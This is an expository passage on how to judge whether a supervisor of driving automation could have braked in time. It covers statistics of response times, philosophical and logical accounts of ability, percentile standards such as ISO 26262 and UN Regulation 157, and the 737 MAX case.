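If 17 of 25 attentive drivers respond in time, an expert can report a 68% chance of a timely response, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time, runs from 48% to 83%. With 68 timely responses among 100 drivers, it still runs from 58% to 76%.

Repeated tests of the same people provide less information than the same number of tests of different people. If half of the log-scale variance comes from lasting differences between people, 100 responses from 10 drivers estimate the median about as precisely as 18 responses from 18 different drivers. An expert who treats all 100 responses as coming from separate drivers will report an interval that is far too narrow.

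Estimates based on judgement can also look precise. Franklin and colleagues had no measured escape times, so each of the three guessed the shortest and longest time a worker would need. Their combined guesses gave the 41.2% probability of running out of time in the tank yard. Each person's guesses alone would have given 3.6%, 13% or 84%, so the decimal place in 41.2% has no practical meaning.

They also made an error when converting the guesses into a bell curve. They took the lowest and highest guesses as the 5th and 95th percentiles and assumed these lie about four standard deviations apart, when the correct distance is about 3.3. Correcting this barely changes the result for the tank yard but raises the small-room probability from 0.3% to 1.2%.

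### Reporting a range

A useful report gives the central estimate, the inputs behind it and the results under other plausible inputs. The NRC does this for an emergency in which operators cool a reactor by pumping in water and releasing it through valves. Its central estimate of the overall probability of failure is 0.82%, nearly all from cognitive error. Different curves for the two times change the probability of running out of time from 0.0013% to 0.35%. Varying both the curves and the judgement of how complicated the procedure is gives a range of 0.55% to 1.2% for overall failure.

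But that range reflects only some of the uncertainty. For the same emergency, the NRC also quotes a failure probability of 2%, calculated with another method, SPAR-H. Changing the inputs of one method cannot reveal an error in the method itself, so an important judgement should rest on a second method or on direct observations where possible.

In a single past collision, the window had one length, even if nobody knows it. The expert can average over the possible lengths, as in the calculation that gave 66%, or show how the chance varies with the length. Showing this variation is more informative when the judgement depends on the window. Doing both in the same estimate would count the uncertainty twice.

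The table below starts from the 58% chance for a fixed 3 s window and changes one input at a time. The input ranges are invented for illustration.

| Input | Plausible range | Chance of timely intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 2.5 to 3.5 s | 43% to 68% |
| Median response time | 2.2 to 2.8 s | 49% to 67% |
| Share of timely braking that works | 80% to 95% | 51% to 61% |
| Log-scale spread | 0.3 to 0.5 | 62% to 55% |
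| Share who respond at all | 90% to 99% | 55% to 60% |

The worst value of every input gives a 25% chance of a timely intervention, and the best values give 88%. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their limits in the same direction, so this range is too wide for most purposes. If each input has a 90% probability of lying within its range, and the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 40% to 70%. The expert could then report a chance of about 60%, probably between 40% and 70%, and add that better evidence about the window would do the most to narrow the range.

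The range for the lost chance has to be calculated separately, because an error in the window affects both supervisors' chances. Leaving aside the shares who respond and whose braking works, a window of 2.5 s gives the attentive supervisor a 50% chance and the supervisor on the phone 16%, while a window of 3.5 s gives them 80% and 44%. The attentive supervisor's chance changes by 30 points, but the lost chance stays between 34 and 38 points. The phone's effect on response time matters much more, since the lower of the two estimates from driving experiments cuts the lost chance to a little over 20 points. An expert who wants to know what the phone contributed should therefore spend less effort on the exact window and more on how much phones slow people down.

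## When a chance of success counts as being able to prevent the harm

In the running example, the attentive supervisor had a 68% chance of braking in time but braked too late. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued, in a footnote about golf, that trying and failing to do something does not show that a person could not have done it. By this reasoning, the supervisor's failure does not show that they could not have prevented the collision.

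### The missed putt

Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He uses the example against the suggestion that "I could have done it" means "I would have succeeded if I had tried", since he did try and still missed. He also doesn't mean that the ball would have gone in on a smoother green, because his claim is about "conditions as they precisely were". More putts from the same spot might confirm that he could have holed that one.

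Austin considers the objection that something must have caused the miss, so the golfer could not have holed the putt. He grants that a modern belief in science may lead people to accept this. But he thinks that belief conflicts with the traditional meaning of "can", which allows a human ability to fail now and then for no reason.

If Austin is right, a late response does not prove that the supervisor was unable to respond in time. But his example does not show how often a person can fail and still have the ability. A golfer presumably holes very short putts nearly every time. The attentive supervisor is more like a golfer facing a longer putt that goes in two times out of three. The supervisor with the phone is like a golfer facing a putt that goes in three times out of ten, and few golfers would kick themselves for missing a putt that difficult.

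The supervisor's ability is also harder to test than the golfer's. The golfer can put the ball back and try again, but the supervisor would not be surprised in the same way a second time, so repeating the event would make them look more capable than they were.

### General and particular ability

In *Can and Can't*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1964) distinguishes a general sense of "can" from a particular one. In the general sense, a typist can type if she normally succeeds when she tries. The particular sense concerns a single action on a single occasion, and whether someone who tried could do it depends entirely on whether she succeeded.

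In Honoré's particular sense of "can", neither supervisor could have braked in time. This sense doesn't help decide whom to blame, because it excuses everyone who tries and fails. It also doesn't apply to a supervisor who never looked up from the phone, since it assumes that the person tried.

The general sense of "able" separates the two supervisors better. The one with the phone succeeds 30% of the time, which is not "normally", while the other's 68% is arguably enough. But the answer depends on how one describes the task. Nearly every driver can brake for a stopped vehicle, though far fewer can reliably do so within 3 s of an unexpected software failure.

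Lucky successes raise the opposite problem. In *Ability modals as causal modals*, Santorio gives the example of Maria, who hits a target by sheer luck. If doing something always showed an ability to do it, her lucky throw would show that she was able to hit the target. Similarly, a supervisor who happens to glance up from the phone at the right moment and brakes in time could brake in time in Honoré's particular sense, but the success is poor evidence that they would manage it again.

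### Success rates and what they hold fixed

Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that a person can do something if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This account fits response times well. Jaster treats a person's track record as only evidence of that proportion, so the account can apply to the supervisor in the running example even though no supervisor has a record of a hundred near-collisions of exactly this kind.

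The proportion depends on which facts one holds fixed when choosing the relevant situations. The table lists several proportions for the same 3 s window.

| Facts held fixed | Chance of braking in time |
|---|---|
| The supervisor is attentive | 68% |
| The supervisor is attentive, but slower than about five in six people | 36% |
| The supervisor is attentive, but a glance at the mirror has used up half a second | 50% |
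| The supervisor is holding a phone | 30% |
| Every detail of the moment, including whatever made the response late | 0% |

The 36% again assumes that half of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. The last row uses Honoré's particular sense of "can". Jaster points out that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one outcome, the success rate with everything fixed must be either 0% or 100%.

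When judging a supervisor, it makes sense to hold fixed what they could not change and vary what was up to them. Jaster observes that people usually leave motives out when they discuss whether someone could have acted otherwise. A person who stays out of the water to keep their hair dry could still have swum. Likewise, a supervisor who took out the phone to read a message could have left it in a pocket, so the relevant chance is 68%. But a slow supervisor could not choose to be quicker, so 36% would be the fairer figure if anyone could measure it. A glance at the mirror is a borderline case. The 68% already averages over such glances, so 50% is appropriate only if an investigator knows that the supervisor glanced away and treats the glance as part of the job.

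Jaster also requires that the person be able to form the intention. A supervisor who has fainted cannot intend to brake, so they cannot prevent the collision, even though they would brake promptly whenever they intended to.

Ability can vary in quality as well as in reliability, and Jaster's account gives weight to both. Quality matters here because braking too late to prevent a collision can still make it less severe. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h and slows by 7 metres per second every second. If the supervisor starts braking 0.2 s too late, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 27 km/h. If they start 0.5 s too late, it hits at about 43 km/h. Treating both simply as failures ignores how much the supervisor reduced the car's speed before impact.

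### Writing the example as a formula

Jaster leaves it to the context to determine what proportion is sufficient. Logicians who study automated systems write the required chance into the claim itself. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas for what an agent can bring about regardless of what other agents do, and probabilistic ATL (PATL) adds a minimum probability. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, build a measure of shared responsibility on PATL. In their notation, the running example becomes

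⟨supervisor⟩ P≥0.6 [◇≤30 braking]

The angle brackets contain the agent, and P≥0.6 means "with a probability of at least 0.6". The diamond means "at some point", and the 30 limits this to the next thirty steps, each lasting a tenth of a second. The formula is true if the supervisor has a strategy that gives at least a 60% chance of braking within 3 s, whatever the other agents do. It counts steps because time in PATL is discrete. *Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) combines strategic ability and probability with continuous time, which suits response times better.

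To check whether the formula is true, an analyst needs a model that lists the supervisor's options at each point and the probabilities of what follows each option. Here the supervisor can watch the road or use the phone, and can brake or not after noticing the problem. The best strategy is to watch the road and brake as soon as possible, which gives a 68% chance of preventing the harm. The formula is therefore true with a threshold of 0.6 and false with a threshold of 0.7.

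The answer also depends on the moment at which the analyst evaluates the formula.

| Moment | Best available chance | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem appears while the supervisor is watching | 68% | true | true | false |
| The problem appears while the supervisor is holding the phone | 30% | true | false | false |
| The supervisor is about to pick up the phone | 68% | true | true | false |

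With p = 0.6, the supervisor with the phone was unable to prevent the collision once the problem had appeared, but was able to just before picking up the phone. Evaluating the formula at the earlier moment therefore avoids treating the phone as an excuse.

### What the supervisor chooses

A strategy in PATL consists of choices, and supervisors do not choose their response time. If the model listed "brake within 1.5 s" as an option, the supervisor could always pick it and the formula would be true even with p = 1. Attentive supervisors respond within 1.5 s about 10% of the time, but they cannot choose to do so on a given occasion.

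Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, show this difference with decision trees, using diamonds for decisions and squares for chance events. In one tree, an automated vehicle approaching a deer decides whether to try to evade it, which works with probability p, or to keep going, which leads to a crash if the deer stays where it is. A tree for the running example would have a diamond for whether to watch or use the phone, another for whether to try to brake, and a square for whether the response comes within 3 s.

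Supervisors have some influence over how fast they respond, for example by keeping a foot near the brake pedal. Such choices change the distribution of response times, but supervisors still cannot choose how fast they will respond on a given occasion. Dividing their attention also changes only the distribution. A supervisor who spends half the time on the phone, without regard to the traffic, has about a 49% chance of braking in time if the problem appears at a random moment.

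The distribution of response times may depend on who is supervising. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) models agents whose capacities differ, for instance in experience or personality. A model of this kind could first draw a fast or slow supervisor at random and then draw a response time for that person. The 68% could then be separated into the effect of who is supervising and the effect of variation in that person's response time.

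### Predicting what others do

PATL uses a worst-case assumption about the other agents' behavior. Bulling and Jamroga (2009), in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, replace it with a prediction of that behavior. Their formula is true if the agent has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least p when the others behave as predicted. In one of their examples, two agents act at the same time and neither can guarantee the outcome alone. But if the second agent is known to choose one of its two actions seven times out of ten, the first can bring about whichever outcome it prefers with probability 0.7.

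The two logics can give different results for the supervisor. Suppose that in 20% of such cases the driver of the stopped vehicle would notice the approaching car and pull away in time, whether or not the supervisor brakes. Under PATL, this makes no difference because the driver might stay put, so the chance of avoiding a collision remains 68%. With Bulling and Jamroga's prediction, it rises to 68% plus a fifth of the remaining 32%, or about 74%. The supervisor then passes a cut-off of 0.7, even though their reactions are no faster. The collision would be avoided 20% of the time even if the supervisor did nothing, so the 74% overstates what the supervisor can contribute.

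In Bulling and Jamroga's models, chance comes only from the other agents' actions. To include response times, an analyst would have to treat them as the moves of an extra player whose predicted behaviour follows the response-time distribution.

### Measuring an attempt

Jan Broersen's work builds on a different family of logics, called stit for "seeing to it that". In standard versions, an agent's choice always brings about its result. *Probabilistic stit logic and its decomposition* (Broersen 2013) relaxes this so that an agent can see to something with a minimum chance of success. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen 2011) defines an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success.

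By this definition, a supervisor who watches the road is attempting to prevent a collision, because watching gives a 68% chance of preventing it and using the phone gives only 30%. A supervisor who picks up the phone is not attempting to prevent it, but starts to if they then see the stopped vehicle and brake as quickly as possible. That attempt has a 30% chance of success. Choosing the best available option counts as an attempt even if its chance of success is only 5%.

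This fits the intuition that the attentive supervisor did what the role requires. But Broersen's probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs about what others are doing at the same moment. A supervisor who is certain that the software never fails will believe that watching and using the phone both maximise the chance of avoiding a collision. Blame would still depend on whether that certainty was reasonable.

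### Problems with any cut-off

Bulling and Jamroga's logic and PATL both work with any cut-off p, but neither determines which cut-off is right. The attentive supervisor counts as able to prevent the collision if the cut-off is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7, even though nothing about the supervisor or the car has changed.

A cut-off on the chance of success also brings back a fixed time limit for each supervisor. An attentive supervisor reaches a 70% chance with a window of 3.08 s, so with a cut-off of p = 0.7, they count as unable to prevent the collision if the window was 3.0 s and able to if it was 3.1 s. For the supervisor with the phone, the equivalent limit is 4.6 s. The estimate of the chance is rarely precise enough for such distinctions, since its plausible range of 40% to 70% includes most cut-offs anyone would propose.

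If being able to do something means having a chance of success above some cut-off, an operator may also be able to deal with each of several alarms but not with all of them. Suppose the cut-off is 90% and an operator has a 95% chance of responding in time to each of ten alarms. The operator can then deal with each alarm, but if the responses are independent, the chance of dealing with all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which is below the cut-off. The chance would be higher if failures tended to cluster, for example because the operator misses several alarms on the same bad night.

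This is less paradoxical than it looks. Austin's golfer could have holed each short putt he missed, but it does not follow that he could have holed them all. Jaster discusses a related example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a darts player can hit the board but cannot reliably hit the upper half, or the lower half, on purpose. Similarly, if being able to do something requires at least a 60% chance of success, the attentive supervisor can brake within 3 s, but cannot brake within 2.5 s (50%) or between 2.5 s and 3 s (18%).

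Verdicts on individual alarms can mislead when combined. Over a hundred alarms, the same operator should expect to miss five and has less than a 1% chance of missing none. An employer who reasons that the operator could have caught each of the five missed alarms, and so had no excuse for missing any, is demanding a perfect record that almost nobody could achieve.

A cut-off causes the opposite error when the chance of success is low. With a cut-off of 60%, a supervisor holding a phone counts as unable to prevent any of ten separate collisions like the one in the running example. Yet this supervisor would prevent three of them on average, and would have a 97% chance of preventing at least one if the responses were independent. Classing every case as "could not have" leaves those three collisions uncounted.

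A cut-off would suit people who have to decide whether to discipline or convict someone, because they need a yes or a no. It also fits the phrase "could have", which sounds like a yes-or-no matter. A cut-off of 50% has some appeal because above it success is more likely than failure. It would also give the expected answers in the running example, counting the attentive supervisor as able to prevent the harm and the one with the phone as unable. But it would also count a doctor who withheld a treatment with a 45% chance of saving a patient as unable to save them, which is hard to accept.

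### Setting the cut-off by the stakes

The doctor's excuse fails because so much was at stake and the burden of trying was small by comparison. This suggests that the cut-off should vary with the stakes and the burden of trying. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the harm exceeds the burden, so the cut-off is the burden divided by the harm. If the collision would do $20,000 of damage and hard braking creates a risk to the car behind valued at $200, the supervisor should try whenever the chance of success is above 1%. An attentive supervisor reaches a 1% chance when the window is about 1 s, and the supervisor with the phone reaches it at about 1.5 s.

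The same calculation applies to watching. Suppose a problem like this one occurs once in a thousand trips. Putting the phone away raises the chance of braking in time on that trip by 38 percentage points, so it is worth 0.001 × 0.38 × $20,000, or $7.60, per trip on average. Using the phone would have to be worth more than $7.60 per trip to justify the risk, even before considering that the people in the other vehicle never agreed to that risk.

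High stakes can also raise the cut-off. Bulling and Jamroga think an all-or-nothing standard is appropriate for life-critical systems, while a reasonable likelihood of success is often enough elsewhere. This is sensible for a designer deciding whether to rely on a supervisor, and regulators who choose a percentile of response times face much the same decision. But it would be absurd to judge the supervisor afterwards by the designer's cut-off, because a worse harm would require a higher chance of prevention before anyone counted as able to prevent it, which would make it easier to excuse a supervisor who did not try. With an all-or-nothing standard, even an attentive supervisor with a 6 s window would count as unable to prevent the harm, because about one response in seventy takes longer than that.

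A cut-off based on stakes therefore works only for a specific decision, such as whether to brake, put the phone away or rely on a supervisor at all. It also does not distinguish between the supervisors in the running example once the problem has appeared, since 68% and 30% are both far above 1%.

### Letting ability come in degrees

The other reply is to drop the cut-off and treat the ability to prevent the harm as a matter of degree. On this view, the attentive supervisor was 68% able to prevent the collision. The supervisor with the phone was 30% able, or 68% able just before picking it up. PATL can express this without changes. The analyst reports the highest value of p for which the formula is true, instead of choosing one value.

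Treating ability as a matter of degree avoids most of the problems above. A small error in the window changes the degree of ability slightly instead of reversing the verdict. The ten alarms are no longer puzzling, because nobody expects ten chances of 95% to combine into another 95%. Very short windows need no special rule, because the degree of ability is practically zero.

One objection is that people do not ordinarily say that someone was "68% able" to do something. But they do call one archer or pianist better than another. Jaster's account allows for both these comparisons and simple statements that a person can do something. The success rate gives the degree of ability, and the context sets how high that rate must be to say that the person can.

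A more serious objection is that degrees only postpone the yes-or-no decision, since an employer still has to dismiss the supervisor or not. But the employer can draw the line when making that decision, and can defend it by comparing how bad it would be to dismiss a careful supervisor with how bad it would be to keep a careless one. That comparison is no reason to say that a supervisor with a 68% chance of braking in time could not have done so.

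## Choosing a percentile as the standard

An employer can weigh each supervisor's case separately, but a car designer has to decide before anyone drives the car how much warning it will give. Designers therefore often use a percentile standard, which sets a response time by the share of people, or of occasions, that meet it. In the running example, the 50th, 85th and 95th percentiles of the attentive response time are 2.5, 3.8 and 4.8 s. A percentile that makes a car safer can make a judgement of fault useless when it is applied afterwards to a supervisor who braked too late.

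### Designers and judges want different things

A cautious designer chooses a slow percentile, such as the 95th, so that nearly every attentive supervisor has time to brake. The drawbacks include more false alarms, because the car has to warn about things further away.

A judge has to work with a window that already exists, and comparing a percentile with that window only brings back the fixed limit, which treats both supervisors alike. If the window is 3 s, both supervisors are at fault under the 50th percentile, including the attentive one, and neither is at fault under the 85th or 95th, even though one had a phone.

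The judge could instead find fault whenever the supervisor's own response time was longer than the percentile. The table shows how often the judge would find fault among supervisors who missed the 3 s window.

| Standard | Response time | Late attentive supervisors at fault | Late supervisors with a phone at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 2.5 s | 100% | 100% |
| 85th percentile | 3.8 s | 46% | 68% |
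| 95th percentile | 4.8 s | 15% | 36% |

With the 95th percentile as the standard, most of the attentive supervisors are now excused, which seems right, but so are almost two thirds of those who were holding a phone. Some supervisors who failed the standard would also have crashed if they had just met it. For example, a supervisor who took 5 s exceeded the 4.8 s limit, but would still have crashed at 4.8 s.

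The 50th percentile is too harsh a standard. Half of all attentive responses are slower, so many supervisors who were doing their job would be judged at fault, including some who prevented the collision, such as one who braked after 2.8 s. No percentile separates all the careful supervisors from all the careless ones, because their response times overlap.

### Controllability in car design

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses percentiles in the design process. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how controllable the hazard is. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, quotes the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". The controllability classes correspond to the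 share of drivers who could avoid the harm.

| Class | Description | Drivers who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The fewer drivers who can cope with a failure, the more reliable the electronics must be, on a scale from A to D. For a failure that could kill someone in a common driving situation, class C1 requires level B, C2 requires level C and C3 requires level D.

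The running example has a 68% chance of timely intervention, which would put it in class C3. The window would have to last 4.2 s for the example to reach C2 and 6.3 s for it to reach C1. In this system, a low percentage justifies demanding more of the manufacturer but does not excuse the supervisor.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) might not even apply to the running example, because it covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. The car's software may have worked as designed but failed to recognise the stopped vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such limitations.

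### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Engineers can test controllability by exposing ordinary drivers to a failure. A European code of practice accepts 20 successes out of 20 as sufficient evidence for class C2. If only 85% of drivers could avoid the harm, 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed with probability 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. Getting 20 successes out of 20 therefore gives 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers can avoid the harm.

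But C2 starts at 90%. The number of drivers needed to show that a share p can cope, with 95% confidence and no failures, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For 90%, this gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 drivers. For the 99% standard of class C1, it needs 299. The next table gives the chance that a test ends without a failure.

| Drivers who can really avoid the harm | All 20 succeed | All 29 succeed |
|---|---|---|
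| 85% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

A system that 95% of drivers can control would fail the 20-driver test almost two times out of three. This is tolerable in design, where a manufacturer whose system fails has to improve it or collect more evidence. It also means a failed test is weak evidence that too few drivers can cope.

Even a perfect test result would be weak evidence about an individual who failed. Suppose an investigator reconstructs a collision and tests 20 attentive supervisors, and all of them brake in time. The true share of attentive supervisors who would brake in time could still be as low as 86%, in which case about one in seven would crash.

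Shinde and colleagues propose grading a driverless car's own emergency manoeuvres by the lower limit of the confidence interval for their success rate, instead of the observed rate. They would also require manufacturers to state the conditions behind each claim, because a fallback that works in theory may fail in sun glare or beside a blocked hard shoulder. The same two requirements would improve claims about human supervisors, for example by changing "all 20 drivers succeeded" to "at least 86% succeed, in daylight, when they expect a test".

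### Imaginary drivers in place of percentiles

UN Regulation 157 specifies how an imaginary driver behaves, rather than what share of real drivers must be able to avoid a collision. It has governed automated lane-keeping systems since 2021 and requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the regulation identifies preventable collisions by simulating "a skilled and attentive human driver".

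The regulation describes two such drivers. The first notices another car cutting in once that car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. This driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 s away at current speeds. The regulation gives no source for these values, though a Japanese car industry document provides some of the background.

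The two delays add up to 1.15 s. In the running example, only about one attentive response in forty is that fast. The comparison is rough because the imaginary driver is already in control of the car and the driver's response is timed from a different moment. Still, a judge who expected the attentive supervisor to brake within 1.15 s would be demanding nearly the fastest response that supervisor ever gives.

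Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both imaginary drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They removed the volunteer's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each imaginary driver respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

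The second imaginary driver predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat.

| Compared with the real driver | Fixed delays | Path prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The first model did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. When it did brake, it typically did so half a second later than the real driver. In all three of its crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model still took its usual 1.15 s to respond. Real drivers tend to respond faster when they have less time, which a fixed delay cannot reproduce.

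The second model typically started braking 0.7 s earlier than the real driver, and in five events more than 2 s earlier. Once, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is meant to, and that the second seems overly careful. The first would classify as unpreventable some collisions that real people prevented. The second might classify a collision as preventable only because it had started braking for a slight drift that a sensible driver would ignore.

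The verdict on the first model is less secure than it looks, because every real driver in the comparison had avoided a crash. Only 3 of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, so drivers who responded too slowly are almost absent. The study shows that the model is slower than careful drivers who avoided a crash, but not whether it is slower than careful drivers in general. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on crashes as well.

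The result also depends on how one describes the event. De Gelder and Op den Camp took manoeuvres from recordings of German motorways and simulated each twice, once as recorded and once using only a few numbers to describe it, as the regulation does. For example, they gave a constant speed to a car whose speed changed as it cut in. The simplification changed which events the imaginary drivers could handle. Similarly, an investigator who reconstructs a collision from a few measurements could make a preventable collision look unpreventable.

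### Waymo's Reference Driver

A newer kind of model calculates the response time instead of assuming it. In June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced its Reference Driver, based on the surprise-driven model of Schumann and colleagues. The simulated driver can swerve as well as brake, and it can slow down before a conflict develops. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

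This avoids the main weakness of the fixed 1.15 s, but a realistic model isn't enough to justify Waymo's description of the simulated driver as careful and competent. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the parameters by hand until the model behaved like the people in earlier studies. A good match shows that the model responds as people do, but matching the average participant doesn't establish how fast a careful person ought to respond.

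Using the model also means choosing a percentile again. Its perception and predictions vary randomly, so the same conflict can end differently from one run to the next. If the simulated driver avoids a collision in 68 of 100 runs, someone still has to decide whether that is often enough to call the collision preventable.

Waymo helped develop the benchmark it uses to evaluate itself, which gives it an interest in the results. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how the benchmark works.

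### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and let auditors examine how they manage safety. They must also monitor how the cars perform on the road and equip them to record safety-relevant data.

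The rules exclude assisted systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so they would not cover the car in the running example. A UN official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

Regulation 157, the Reference Driver and the new rules all use human performance as a benchmark for machines, and they are not suited to judging a supervisor. The imaginary driver in these benchmarks is already driving, while a supervisor first has to realise that the automation is failing. A demanding benchmark also makes sense for a machine because engineers can redesign a machine that falls short. They cannot redesign a person's reaction time, so a benchmark that is good for road safety may be unfair to the supervisor.

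### The four seconds of the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed a fixed response time for pilots, and that assumption failed badly. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. The pilots then had to recognise the problem and counteract it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

Boeing had assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would respond within about 4 s. In its final report in 2020, the congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 s to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

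A single slow response can make an assumed percentile implausible, though it cannot establish the true one. If 4 s were the 95th percentile of a log-normal distribution with the same spread as in the running example, only about one response in 24,000 would take 10 s or more. After such a response, it is far more likely that 4 s was not a high percentile or that the spread was much wider.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 safety recommendations that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree, so the test pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than the crews who crashed. The board recommended that safety assessments consider how all the alerts together affect the pilots' response.

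If a judge had used the 4-second figure to decide whether the pilots were at fault, Boeing's mistake would have counted as evidence against them.

### Choosing the comparison group

A percentile also has to refer to a particular group of people. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes controllability as the ability of an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. This leaves out people who are drunk, ill or untrained, so the 90% and 99% limits apply only to the remaining drivers. Shinde and colleagues note that the classes also assume an attentive driver.

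NHTSA's hazard ratings show how much that assumption matters. The agency rated five hazards of a lane-centring system in a Level 2 car, once for an engaged driver and once for a disengaged one. The required safety level rose from B to D for four of the hazards when the driver was disengaged. The fifth, in which the car steers too far, required level D in both cases. NHTSA counted disengagement as foreseeable misuse. It cited one study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 s after an alert, and others in which drivers needed around 10 s to refocus on the road.

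A designer should therefore include the supervisor with the phone in the comparison group, since some supervisors will predictably use phones and put other people at risk. A judge should leave that supervisor out, because otherwise each additional person who uses a phone makes the standard more lenient for everyone. If a fifth of supervisors held a phone, the 85th percentile for all supervisors would rise from 3.8 s to 4.2 s, and if half of them did, it would rise to 4.8 s.

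Training is a reason to compare a supervisor with a narrower group. Suppose a course reduced the median attentive response time from 2.5 to 2 s, which would raise the chance of braking within 3 s to 84%. A company that employs trained safety drivers could reasonably compare them with others who took the course. Comparing an ordinary car owner with that group would mean blaming the owner for lacking training that nobody offered.

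### When the supervisor is naturally slow

The narrowest group contains only the person being judged. Suppose again that half of the log-scale variance comes from lasting differences between people. A supervisor slower than about five in six others has a median response time of 3.3 s and an 85th percentile of 4.4 s. A supervisor faster than about five in six others has a median of 1.9 s and an 85th percentile of 2.5 s. If both brake after 3.2 s, only the fast supervisor is at fault under a standard set at each person's own 85th percentile, and neither is at fault under an objective standard of 3.8 s.

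Objective standards are unfair in a different way. A typical attentive supervisor would exceed 3.8 s on about 7% of occasions, while the slow one, watching just as carefully, would exceed it on 32%. Raising the standard to the 95th percentile, 4.8 s, reduces these figures to 1% and 9%. The slow supervisor would then rarely be at fault, though still nine times as often as the typical one.

Fitting the standard to the person is also difficult in practice, because hardly any supervisor has had enough reaction times measured. If the car's records supplied these measurements, a supervisor who had often been inattentive would get a more lenient standard.

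Another argument for an objective standard is that people on the road bear the same risk whether a supervisor is slow by nature or by carelessness, and they cannot tell which car to avoid. This argument is strongest when applied to compensation. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. Lord Denning, one of the judges, wrote that the learner was not morally at fault but was legally liable, partly because she was insured.

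An objective standard can decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame. A supervisor's natural slowness should count as an excuse when assigning blame, since the supervisor did not choose it. But a supervisor who knows they are slow can turn down the job or keep a foot near the brake, and can deserve blame for doing neither. A supervisor who never found out, because nobody tested them, had no reason to do either.

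## What a late response shows about the supervisor

In the running example, a supervisor who brakes after 4 s has missed the 3 s window but may have done nothing wrong. Attentive supervisors take longer than 3 s about a third of the time, so the response may be an unlucky draw from a good distribution of reaction times. It may also come from a worse distribution, such as that of a supervisor holding a phone. Only a worse distribution can indicate a fault, and even then the supervisor may be naturally slow.

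### Working back from the response time

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely it is that a late supervisor was holding a phone. Suppose that 20% of supervisors hold a phone and the rest are attentive. If 1,000 supervisors face the stopped vehicle, 140 of the 200 phone users brake too late, as do 259 of the 800 attentive supervisors. Phone users therefore make up 140 of the 399 late supervisors, so a late response raises the probability of a phone from 20% to only 35%. Almost two thirds of the late supervisors were watching the road.

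The exact response time is more informative than the bare fact of lateness. Bayes' rule then takes the form

odds of a phone after the response = odds before × likelihood ratio

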